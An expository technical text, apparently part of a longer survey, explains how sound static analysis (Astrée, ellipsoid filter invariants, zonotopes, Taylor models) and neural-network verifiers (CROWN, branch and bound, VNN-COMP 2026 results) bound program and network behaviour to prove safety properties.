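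Astrée assumes the declared range of the switch without checking it, so the proof is worthless if the range is wrong. The tool therefore lists all such assumptions in its report so that engineers can check them again when the program or its environment changes. The hint in G_P does not carry this risk, because partitioning only changes how Astrée divides up the work. A badly chosen hint can waste time but cannot make a false result look proved.

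### Fewer alarms at the price of soundness

Most commercial tools instead reduced false alarms by giving up soundness, which means they can miss bugs. Coverity began selling a bug finder in 2002, and by the end of 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it for more than a billion lines of code. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), an account by its developers, describes the tool as unsound. The tool ignores constructs that cause many false reports and can skip whole functions or files. When the developers have to choose, they usually prefer fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

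Coverity's customers start to ignore the tool once more than 30 percent of its reports are false, and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Coverity aims for less than 20 percent with its established checks. It measures false alarms as a share of reports, whereas Blanchet and colleagues were worried about alarms as a share of the program. In the first Airbus analysis, at least 456 of the 467 alarms, or 98 percent, were false, far above Coverity's target.

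Customers also dismiss true reports that they don't understand. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end of an array. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, partly because these errors were harder to explain to users than to find. At Airbus, the person reading the alarms had the time and motivation to understand each one.

Cousot and colleagues describe several ways tools give up soundness. Suppose a program writes 42 through a pointer, and the analyzer can only narrow the target to 1,000 variables. A sound analyzer has to allow for a change to any of them, and may lose good bounds on hundreds of variables. An unsound one can ignore the write and keep its bounds, which are now wrong for at least one variable.

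Other tools treat a program's integers as ideal mathematical integers, which have no size limit. For example, a binary search adds the lowest and highest positions in the range it is searching and halves the sum, which is correct for ideal integers. But with 30,000 entries and 16-bit positions, the sum can exceed the limit of 32,767, and Astrée raises an alarm.

Cousot and colleagues compare hiding alarms from users to burying one's head in the sand. They concede that unsound tools can succeed on programs with many bugs, where any help finding them is welcome. For Airbus, however, Miné and Delmas (2015), in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, accept bug finders as debugging aids but rule them out for verification, because a program may still fail even if the tool gives no warnings.

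### Concurrent programs

The same method did not eliminate false alarms in AstréeA, which extends Astrée to concurrent programs. Airbus supplied a 1.6-million-line program with about a dozen threads, which are sequences of instructions that share memory and can interrupt one another. The order of execution can vary from run to run, and a sound analysis must cover every order the operating system allows.

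AstréeA analyzes each thread separately and records the values that thread may write to shared variables. It then reanalyzes the threads, letting each read the values the others may have written, and repeats this until no new values appear. Miné, Mauborgne and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level* with a shared counter, which a lock prevents two threads from changing at the same time. One thread adds 1 and resets anything above 100 to 100, while the other subtracts 1 if the counter is positive. In the first round, the analysis of the second thread finds nothing to subtract because it does not yet include the first thread's additions. The second round includes them, and the third produces no new values. The analyzer concludes that the counter lies in $[0,100]$ when both threads have finished. In the experience of Miné and colleagues, about six rounds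 were enough, whatever the size of the program.

The first prototype recorded only one interval for each thread and shared variable. It kept no information about when a thread wrote a value or what other variables contained at the time. The analysis finished in a few tens of hours, but it raised a few tens of thousands of alarms, according to Miné's *AstréeA*. A second project, coordinated by David Delmas of Airbus, started in December 2011 and ran for four years. Its goal was zero false alarms, according to its summary on the website of the French national research agency (ANR), *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*.

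The team again extended AstréeA, this time to track some relations between shared variables and to take account of thread priorities, since a low-priority thread cannot interrupt a more urgent one that is still running. They also added domains for data structures that had not occurred in the earlier programs. By about 2015 around a thousand alarms remained, which was a large improvement but still too many for an automatic proof, and Miné called the tool a work in progress.

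Astrée itself became able to analyze concurrent programs in 2016, with support for several common operating-system standards. AbsInt now advertises in *Fast and sound static analysis* that "very few or even zero false alarms" are possible, though this is a general claim about the tool and not a count for the Airbus program. Airbus does not depend on concurrent analysis for its most critical software. Miné and Delmas explain that flight-control programs run on dedicated computers with a simple, deterministic design, which Airbus chose partly to make verification easier.

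## Why do computed bounds grow in loops, and what contains them?

Too much widening inflated the bounds on the SYNC macro in the Airbus trial, but bounds can grow in a loop even without widening. Each pass starts from the previous pass's bounds, so any looseness compounds, and a flight-control program makes millions of passes. The looseness has two causes, which need different remedies. Dependency loss arises when the analyzer evaluates a formula, and the wrapping effect arises when it stores the result.

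### Dependency loss

Suppose X lies in $[0,1]$ and the program executes `X = X - 0.2*X`. The new value is 0.8 times the old one, so its true range is $[0,0.8]$. An analyzer that evaluates the formula piece by piece finds that 0.2X lies in $[0,0.2]$ and then subtracts:

$$[0,1] - [0,0.2] = [-0.2,\,1].$$

The formula could equal −0.2 only if X were 0 where it first appears and 1 where it appears again. This cannot happen in any run, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated quantities.

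In a loop, the error grows quickly. Each pass shrinks the true range by a fifth and widens the computed one by a fifth. After ten passes the true range is about $[0,0.11]$, while the computed range is about $[-3.04,3.15]$.

This example comes from Blanchet and colleagues, whose solution is to simplify each expression before inserting the intervals. Astrée rewrites the expression as a sum of variables with constant coefficients, which turns X − 0.2X into 0.8X. As with octagons, it adds an allowance for rounding. It also evaluates the original expression with plain intervals and uses the simplified one only if that check finds no possible error, because simplifying could remove an operation that overflows.

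Related quantities can also appear on different lines. Code generators produce sequences such as `Z = X; Y = X - Z;`, where Y is always 0. Cousot and colleagues describe a domain that stores the expression assigned to each variable, so Astrée can substitute X for Z and compute that Y is 0.

Division is harder to simplify. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives the example $x/(1+x)$ for $x$ in $[1,2]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[1/3,1]$, but the true range is $[1/2,2/3]$. Rewriting the function as $1 - 1/(1+x)$ gives the exact range because $x$ appears only once. Such a form is hard to find for most complicated formulas.

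### The wrapping effect

Now take two variables, $x$ and $y$, each in $[-1,1]$, and let every pass of a loop rotate the point $(x,y)$ by 45 degrees:

$$x' = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y' = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each variable appears only once in each formula, so there is no dependency loss, and intervals give the exact range, $[-\sqrt2,\sqrt2]$, for both results. But the possible points form a tilted square, and the analyzer can store only an upright box. The smallest upright box around the square has twice its area, and its corners, such as $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$, are points that no run can reach.

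The next pass rotates the whole box, including those corners, and the analyzer has to draw a new box around the result. The bounds grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each time. After ten passes, the box is 32 times as wide as at the start and has 1,024 times the area, but the true set has turned 450 degrees and is back on the original square.

The computed bounds grow more when a rotation is split into smaller steps. Each step that rotates by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the width of the bounds by $\cos\theta+\sin\theta$. A full turn therefore widens them 16-fold in eight steps of 45 degrees and about 480-fold in 360 steps of one degree.

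Ramon Moore, a founder of interval arithmetic, observed the effect in 1965, according to Neher and colleagues. His classic example was also a rotation, the path of an undamped oscillator. Bounds grow the same way in neural networks, but with each layer instead of each pass through a loop. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that interval bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers in networks trained in the ordinary way.

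### A filter in flight software

Flight-control programs contain many digital filters, short routines that smooth a stream of sensor readings. In simplified form, a second-order filter computes

$$X' = aX - bY + t, \qquad Y' = X,$$

where $t$ is the new input, X is the latest output and Y is the output before that. Take $a = 1.5$, $b = 0.7$ and inputs between −1 and 1, with X and Y starting at 0.

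This filter's output stays small. An input of 1 contributes 1 to the output immediately, 1.5 on the next pass, 1.55 on the one after, and then amounts that change sign from time to time and shrink toward zero. The sizes of all these contributions add up to about 9.3, which is the largest output that any sequence of inputs can produce.

With intervals, the analyzer can't prove any bound. If X and Y both lie in $[-M,M]$, the computed upper bound on the new X is $1.5M + 0.7M + 1$, which is greater than $M$ whatever $M$ is. Without widening, the computed bound would exceed the largest single-precision number after about 140 loop iterations, or 1.4 seconds of flight.

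The cause is again a rotation. In slanted coordinates, each pass of this filter turns the point (X, Y) by about 26 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.84. This shrinking is too weak to offset the growth of the box that must enclose the rotated points. Octagons fail on such filters too because, as Cousot and colleagues put it, "some corner always sticks out."

Supplying the correct bounds by hand doesn't enable the analyzer to prove them. Suppose an engineer specifies, correctly, that X and Y always stay between −9.3 and 9.3. An analyzer that has only this box must allow for X = 9.3 and Y = −9.3 at the same time, which would make the next output about 21.5. The proof by induction fails because the box also contains states that the filter never reaches.

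### The ellipse

Blanchet and colleagues found these filters by inspecting the parts of the program where the analyzer had no information at all about some variables. They then looked for an invariant by hand. The one they found limits the quantity

$$Q(X,Y) = X^2 - aXY + bY^2.$$

To see why it works, first set the input to zero. The new state is $X' = aX - bY$ and $Y' = X$, so

$$\begin{aligned}
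Q(X',Y') &= (aX-bY)^2 - a(aX-bY)X + bX^2 \\
&= (aX-bY)(-bY) + bX^2 \\
&= b\,(X^2 - aXY + bY^2) = b\,Q(X,Y).
\end{aligned}$$

Each pass multiplies Q by $b$. When $a^2 < 4b$, the points with $Q = k$ form an ellipse for any positive $k$. If $b$ is also between 0 and 1, each pass moves the state from one ellipse to a smaller one of the same shape and tilt. Here $a^2$ is 2.25 and $b$ is 0.7, so $4b$ is 2.8 and both conditions hold.

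The input pushes the state outward again. Because Q is positive except at the origin, its square root behaves like a distance and obeys the triangle inequality. An input $t$ shifts the state by $t$ in the X direction, which is a distance of $|t|$ in this measure. If $Q \le k$ before the pass and inputs never exceed $t_M$ in size, then afterwards

$$\sqrt{Q(X',Y')} \le \sqrt{b}\,\sqrt{k} + t_M.$$

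The ellipse is an invariant if the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt k$, which means

$$k \ge \left(\frac{t_M}{1-\sqrt b}\right)^2.$$

For the example, $\sqrt{0.7}$ is about 0.837, so $k$ has to be at least about 37.5. To get a range for X, note that for a given X, Q is smallest when $Y = aX/2b$. Its value there is $X^2(1 - a^2/4b)$, and this can't exceed $k$. Therefore

$$|X| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{bk}{4b-a^2}} \approx 13.8.$$

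That is looser than 9.3 but more than enough to rule out an overflow.

The ellipsoid domain in Astrée automates this argument. The analyzer recognizes assignments of the right form and reads $a$ and $b$ from the code, so it only has to find $k$. It computes a first value of $k$ from the interval bounds on X and Y, updates that value with the formula on each pass, and widens it through thresholds if necessary. It then passes the resulting range for X back to the interval domain.

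These filters also have a reset that gives X and Y new values, which can cause dependency loss again. Suppose the reset sets both variables to the same number between −10 and 10. Then Q is at most 20, so the ellipse with $k = 37.5$ contains every possible point. If the analyzer doesn't account for X and Y being equal, it must allow for X = 10 and Y = −10, where Q is 320, and the bound on X rises from 13.8 to about 40. Blanchet and colleagues therefore included a special rule for variables that the analyzer has proved equal.

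### What rounding adds

The derivation assumes exact arithmetic. Let $f$ be the largest relative error of a floating-point operation, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision. Blanchet and colleagues replace the bound on $\sqrt{Q(X',Y')}$ with

$$\left(\sqrt b + \frac{4f\,(|a|\sqrt b + b)}{\sqrt{4b-a^2}}\right)\sqrt k + (1+f)\,t_M.$$

In the example, the fraction adds less than a millionth to $\sqrt b$ and raises the smallest possible $k$ by about 0.0003. The fraction matters only when $\sqrt b$ is so close to 1 that the sum in parentheses reaches 1, because then no value of $k$ works and the proof fails.

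Rounding alone can make other computations drift. Bertrane and colleagues mention a variable that the program divides by a constant at the start of each loop pass and multiplies by the same constant at the end. Its value would never change in exact arithmetic, but rounding could increase it slightly on every pass, so no fixed bound is an invariant. Astrée derives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of passes, but at a tiny rate. Over the 3.6 million passes of a ten-hour flight, the bound grows by a factor of about 1.43 in single precision and by less than a millionth in double precision. The proof therefore depends on the maximum flight time engineers declare.

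### Keeping recent inputs separate

The ellipse gives 13.8 instead of 9.3 because it assumes that every input pushes the state in the worst possible direction. Feret's *Static Analysis of Digital Filters* reduces this loss by calculating the exact contributions of the most recent inputs and using the ellipse only for older ones. If the analyzer treats the last 20 inputs of the example exactly, they contribute at most 9.03 and the rest at most 0.37, for a bound of 9.4. Treating more inputs exactly eventually stops helping because rounding errors accumulate in the coefficients, so Astrée chooses the number separately for each filter.

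The gain is larger for filters that respond to changes in the input. Take $S' = 0.9S + E' - E$, where $E'$ is the new input and $E$ the previous one, both between −1 and 1, and $S$ starts at 0. If the analyzer treats $E' - E$ as an arbitrary number in $[-2,2]$, it computes a bound of 20 on $|S|$. The correct bound is 2, because each input is added on one pass and subtracted on the next, so most of its effect cancels. The analyzer does not account for this cancellation because of dependency loss across the two passes.

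Feret tested the filter domains on the same 132,000-line program that Blanchet and colleagues had used:

| Treatment of filters | Warnings | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special domain | 639 | 69 | 55 min |
| Ellipses and similar rough bounds | 10 | 120 | 1 h 57 min |
| Recent inputs treated exactly | 6 | 72 | 1 h 14 min |

The most precise version took slightly longer per iteration than the rough one but finished sooner because it needed far fewer iterations. Feret found that changing three lines of the program, without altering its behavior, would remove the last six warnings.

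### Boxes in moving coordinates

Mathematicians encountered the wrapping effect long before this, when they computed guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. These equations describe how physical systems such as aircraft move, so the mathematicians' methods are also relevant to closed loops.

In each small time step, Moore's original method first finds a rough box that contains the solution for the whole step. It then uses a Taylor expansion to compute a tighter box for the end of the step, using the rough box to bound the error. This takes little computation, but the boxes never get narrower, even when the true set of solutions shrinks. On a rotating system they grow exponentially.

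One remedy is to let the coordinates move with the solution. The program stores a box and a matrix that turns and stretches it, which together describe a slanted box (a parallelepiped). Each step updates the matrix, so the program has to enclose only the small new errors. For a pure rotation, this removes nearly all the growth. But if the system shrinks the set faster in one direction than in another, the axes gradually become nearly parallel, and enclosing even a small error requires a long, thin parallelepiped. Neher and colleagues say this method usually breaks down.

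Rudolf Lohner solved this by replacing the slanted axes with perpendicular ones at every step, giving priority to the longest edge of the set. The program pays for this with a matrix factorization per step, and the work for that grows with the cube of the number of variables. Neher and colleagues compared the three methods on linear systems with three variables, starting from a box 0.002 wide and aiming for time 100:

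| System | Plain boxes | Slanted boxes | Lohner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | finished | stopped at 52.6 | finished |
| Rotating | stopped at 76.5 | finished | finished |
| Rotating and shrinking | stopped at 85.5 | stopped at 75.2 | finished |

Even Lohner's boxes have flat sides, so they can't fit curved sets tightly. A nonlinear system can bend a set into a crescent, and a box around the crescent also contains the points in its hollow, which are outside the set.

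### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a small interval for everything the polynomial leaves out. The variables of the polynomial are the unknown starting values. Neher and colleagues work through the system $u' = v$, $v' = u^2$ (here the prime means a rate of change), with $u$ starting between 0.95 and 1.05 and $v$ between −1.05 and −0.95. They write the starting values as $1 + a$ and $-1 + b$, with $a$ and $b$ between −0.05 and 0.05. After a time step of 0.1,

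$$u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [-0.00005,\ 0.00008].$$

The formulas for $u$ and $v$ both contain $a$ and $b$, so the model preserves the relation between $u$ and $v$. Repeated terms cancel by ordinary algebra, which limits dependency loss. The polynomials can also describe curved sets, which limits wrapping. Dependency loss and wrapping still affect the small interval at the end, but only that interval.

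That small interval can still ruin the result. On the rotating system in the table, the simplest Taylor model method ended with bounds of about $10^{37}$. Practical programs therefore combine Taylor models with moving coordinates like Lohner's. With this combination, COSY Infinity followed the nonlinear example to time 6, whereas Lohner's program AWA stopped at 3.75. On the rotating system, however, COSY Infinity needed 3,546 steps and AWA needed 449, though Neher and colleagues attribute part of that difference to their own poor choice of settings.

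Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, traces the idea to Oscar Lanford around 1980 and credits Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino with popularizing it from 1996. Its best-known success by 2002 was guaranteed bounds on an asteroid's motion. Neumaier is skeptical of broader claims for the method. It works well when the starting values are uncertain by a few percent, but on wide ranges it usually overestimates badly and can be worse than plain intervals. Astrée has to cover full sensor ranges, which are wide in this sense.

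The size of the polynomials is another obstacle. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables can have $\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients. That is only 190 for two variables and degree 18, but with the 10,000 variables of the Airbus program, even degree 2 would require about 50 million coefficients for each quantity to be bounded.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a center point plus a sum of line segments:

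$$Z = \{\, c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_m g_m \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \,\}.$$

The vectors $g_i$, called generators, give the direction and length of the segments. A square is a zonotope with two generators. A program can rotate it exactly by rotating each generator, so ten rotations by 45 degrees cause no growth apart from rounding.

Zonotopes can also follow the digital filter exactly. Each pass transforms the existing generators and adds one for the new input. After 20 passes from zero, there are 20 generators, and the bound on X is 9.03, the exact maximum at that time. But after a ten-hour flight there would be 3.6 million generators.

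Programs that use zonotopes therefore have to reduce the zonotopes' order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. They replace each zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators, for example by putting a box around the sum of the shortest segments. In *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff compare ways to do this tightly. Every reduction wraps the set again, so keeping fewer generators saves computing time but makes the bounds looser. *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* automates the choice of how many to keep by limiting the distance between the original set and the reduced one.

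### An invariant that fits the component

These methods follow a set forward one step at a time, so their results usually cover a limited period, and longer periods take more computation. The ellipse holds for any number of passes through the loop and needs one number per filter. It is less exact than the zonotope, but Astrée only has to show that the output can't overflow.

A tool probably could not have found the ellipse by itself. Some verification methods use failed attempts to refine their bounds automatically. Cousot and colleagues point out that, for the filter, such a method would have to derive the ellipse, a way to store it and the algorithms to compute with it from a series of boxes or octagons that fail. Bertrane and colleagues considered a polygon with many sides as a substitute, but choosing the sides is almost as difficult as discovering the ellipse. An analyzer could find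 them only by computing with general polyhedra and delaying widening as long as possible, which takes a great deal of computation.

The quaternion domain for the cargo spacecraft also relied on known mathematics. A quaternion's norm is the square root of the sum of its four squared components. When a program multiplies two quaternions, the components can change in complicated ways, but the norm of the result is the product of the two norms. An interval for the norm therefore limits all four components, however the spacecraft turns.

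In both cases, the people who wrote the domain could use a theory of the component that predated the program. Control engineers choose $a$ and $b$ to make a filter stable, and the ellipse is a way to prove it. Training a neural network gives no such theory of its weights, so verifiers for neural control loops mostly use general shapes such as Taylor models and zonotopes and have to limit their growth.

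## How well can a neural network be bounded on its own?

A ReLU network has no loops, so a verifier needs neither invariants nor widening. It takes a set of inputs, usually a box with one range per input, and passes it through the layers once. If every output in the resulting set satisfies the property, the proof is complete. The ReLU units make this hard, because a bound that covers both the active and inactive states of a unit is loose.

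Katz and colleagues based their 2017 method on constraint solving. A year later, Timon Gehr and colleagues published AI2. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) credits AI2 with applying abstract interpretation to neural networks. Most current verifiers build on two methods, CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019). Different groups developed them, but *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes them as mathematically identical. Both compute linear bounds, a lower and an upper linear function of the input that enclose the network's output.

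### Linear bounds for one unit

Suppose the verifier has found that the input $v$ of a ReLU unit lies in $[l,u]$. The unit always outputs $v$ if $l \ge 0$ and always outputs zero if $u \le 0$. In either case the unit is called stable, and the verifier can describe it exactly because it is linear on the whole range.

An unstable unit has $l < 0 < u$. Its graph is flat from $(l,0)$ to the origin and then rises to $(u,u)$. The graph never goes above the straight line between its two endpoints, and this line has slope $u/(u-l)$. It also never goes below 0 or below $v$. Together,

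$$\max(0,v) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}.$$

The three lines form a triangle, the tightest enclosure with straight sides for a single unit. For inputs in $[-1,1]$, the upper line is $(v+1)/2$, which allows an output of 0.5 at $v=0$, where the true output is 0.

Keeping both lower lines for every unit can make the number of constraints grow exponentially with the number of layers. DeepPoly and CROWN therefore keep one lower line, either 0 or $v$. With 0, the area between the bounds is $u(u-l)/2$, and with $v$ it is $-l(u-l)/2$, so 0 is tighter when $u$ is smaller than $-l$. Any line $\lambda v$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is also a sound lower bound. Newer versions of CROWN adjust these slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimization that trains networks, until the final bounds stop improving.

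### From one unit to a whole network

The absolute value of $x$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a network with two hidden units. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, each unit's output lies in $[0,1]$, so intervals give $[0,2]$ for the sum. The true range is $[0,1]$. The linear upper bounds do better:

$$\frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The two occurrences of $x$ cancel, much as Astrée simplifies X − 0.2X. Linear bounds limit dependency loss because they keep each unit's relation to the inputs.

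In a larger network, the verifier starts at the output and works backward. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function that is never smaller than the output. Its maximum over a box of inputs is easy to find, because each input can be set separately to one end of its range. The same procedure with the lines exchanged gives the lower bound.

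The verifier needs $l$ and $u$ for every unit before it can draw these lines, so it must run the procedure layer by layer. Loose bounds in an early layer widen the ranges in later ones. Wider ranges make more units unstable and enlarge the triangles, so the looseness compounds with depth.

The larger of two numbers is also easy to write as a network, $\max(x,y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. Let both numbers lie in $[0,1]$, so that the true maximum is 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 2. The linear bound for the unit is $(x-y+1)/2$, so the output is at most

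$$y + \frac{x-y+1}{2} = \frac{x+y+1}{2} \le 1.5.$$

This is better than 2 but not exact. A verifier that had to prove that the output stays below 1.2 would fail.

### What bounds alone cannot prove

Baader and colleagues proved that even the full triangle for every unit cannot give exact bounds on $\max(x,y)$ for all boxes, whatever network computes it. This is surprising, because evaluating the maximum at two corners of a box is enough to find its exact range. With a single variable, however, triangles can give exact bounds for every convex function made of straight segments, such as the absolute value, if the network has the right form.

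Interval analysis is weaker still. Mirman and colleagues considered the task of sorting points on a line into two classes, where every input in a box around a point should get the same class as that point. They proved that even with only three points, interval analysis can fail to prove the correct class for at least one box, whatever the shape of the ReLU network.

They give a limit for networks with one hidden layer. The points are two units apart with alternating classes, and the goal is to prove that each point keeps its class within a radius $\alpha$ of at most 1. Interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network when there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, which is nine points when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Some networks with one hidden layer do classify all these points robustly, so the limit comes from the interval analysis.

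An earlier theorem shows that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that intervals bound its output to within that tolerance. This is compatible with the three-point theorem because the latter requires proofs right up to the border between two classes, where the output approaches zero and any fixed tolerance is too large.

The triangle treats each unit separately. A multi-neuron relaxation also uses relations between units in the same layer. In the maximum example, $x$ and $y$ are at most 1, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ is at most $1-y$. Adding $y$ gives an upper bound of exactly 1. Tools had used such relations for years, but it was unclear whether enough of them would always give exact bounds.

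*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that these relaxations do not always give exact bounds. In its example, the first layers turn a square of inputs into a triangle with corners at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), plus two spikes along the axes that reach (2,0) and (0,2). The remaining layers compute $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, which is never less than 1 on this shape. But any convex set that contains both spikes also contains the midpoint of their tips, (1,1), where the formula gives 0. A convex relaxation of this shape therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0.

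Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times as large, so the error has no general limit. Bounding several layers together removes the problem only if the verifier treats the whole network as one block. Mao and colleagues have checked all their proofs by computer in the proof language Lean.

Bounds can also have curved sides. Quadratic constraints can describe one ReLU exactly, since its output $y$ for input $v$ satisfies $y \ge 0$, $y \ge v$ and $y(y-v)=0$. Combining these constraints into an optimization problem for a whole network still gives loose bounds, and solving it takes more computation than using linear bounds. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) reduces the looseness by adding constraints that couple different units.

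Networks with other activation functions need an extra step, because the two lines CROWN uses to bound a function can be far apart if the function rises and falls over a wide input range. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces each such function with straight segments plus an error bound. It divides a fixed number of segments across the whole network, giving more to the units that contribute most to the total error. The paper tests this on networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, which are small by the standards of ReLU verification.

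### Branch and bound

If one enclosure of both states is too loose, the verifier can examine each state separately. For the maximum, when $x \ge y$, the unit passes on $x-y$ and the output is $x$, which is at most 1. Otherwise, the unit returns 0 and the output is $y$, which is also at most 1. Splitting once therefore lowers the bound from 1.5 to 1, which is exact.

Branch and bound repeats this until every case is settled. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verification methods are special cases of it. Let $g(x)$ be a number that is positive whenever the network's behavior on input $x$ is correct. For a policy, $g$ could be the margin by which a forbidden action loses to the best one. The verifier computes a lower bound on $g$ over all the inputs in question:

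1. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds for this case, and the verifier closes it.
2. If the verifier finds an actual input where $g$ is negative, it has a counterexample, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise it splits the case in two and starts again with each half.

A branch-and-bound verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of an unstable unit. Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, but $2^{3072}$ boxes for a small color image with 3,072 values. For networks with many inputs, splitting on units is far more efficient, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

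Once every unit is fixed in one state, the network is linear and the check is easy. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks: with unlimited time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds make the search feasible. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that after each split the verifier recomputes the ranges of the other units, and often some have become stable, so it never has to branch on them. The verifier can also close a case long before all units are fixed.

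The worst case remains exponential. If $s$ units need splitting, the search can produce $2^s$ cases, about a trillion for 40 units. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that large gains in competitions don't change this. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases, sometimes exponentially, as Mao and colleagues show for multi-neuron relaxations, but each case then takes longer, so the total time may go up or down.

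Astrée's trace partitioning and decision trees also examine cases separately, but its developers could tell from the code where a few cases would be enough. A network's units have no comparable structure, so a verifier relies on rules of thumb to choose the next split. *Learning to Split* describes a verifier that uses reinforcement learning to make this choice.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues built in 2017, delays splitting as long as possible. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as a lazy treatment of the ReLUs. Reluplex first ignores the ReLUs and solves only the linear part of the problem. It then repairs the units whose values don't fit the ReLU function, and splits only when repairs are not enough. This let it handle networks ten times as large as earlier tools could.

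Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and those properties became a standard benchmark. Verifiers check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original Reluplex runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than six seconds on each of the first 55 problems in the published list. Part of this progress is due to hardware, since all three ran on graphics processors, but much of it comes from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that computes CROWN bounds without splitting, found only 54 of the 139 proofs.

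### The 2026 competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the organizers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, grouped into 24 benchmarks. The networks classify images, malware and sentences, predict flows in power grids, estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and control vehicles. The smallest network has about 100 parameters and the largest has 138 million.

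A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
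| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

The winner, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, solved 94 percent of the problems. Vibecheck uses a similar combination of methods. Its two developers had the AI programming tool Claude Code write it in two months. One of them is Bak, who worked with Tran on the closed-loop study of ACAS Xu.

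PyRAT comes from CEA, the French agency that also developed Fluctuat, and its makers say it is based on abstract interpretation. It encloses the values in each layer in zonotopes and splits inputs on small networks and units on large ones. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it had also come third the year before. The winner belongs to the same family, because it uses linear bounds, which the original paper on DeepPoly presents as an abstract domain.

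The 94 percent is not an estimate for an arbitrary network, because participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track and teams can tune their tools to each one. Some benchmarks are harder than a random sample would be. The one based on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, leaves out all images for which plain CROWN already gives a proof. Others are easy, such as the malware benchmark, where SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 problems.

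The number of parameters is also a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Some of the large network's properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of its units stable. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose than a ReLU. For three traffic-sign networks with weights restricted mostly to +1 and −1, no tool proved any property, though the winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems.

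### An alarm without a cause

An "unknown" verdict resembles a false alarm from Astrée in that the property may well be true, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The two differ in what a person can do next.

For the alarm in G_P, the Airbus engineers could read the code and find which fact the analyzer had lost. An inconclusive run on a network ends with something like a lower bound of −0.3 on a margin that should be positive. The verifier can list the unstable units that loosen the bound most, but nobody can tell from the purpose of unit 217, for example, that its input is never negative. Engineers therefore have no fact to supply, and refinement consists of more splitting, which the tool does by itself.

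A neural network verifier needs only computing time, whereas Blanchet and colleagues spent years reading code and designing new domains for Astrée. The verifier also searches for counterexamples, and when it finds one, anyone can run the network on that input and see the failure. Astrée's alarms came without such inputs, so someone had to work out which were real.

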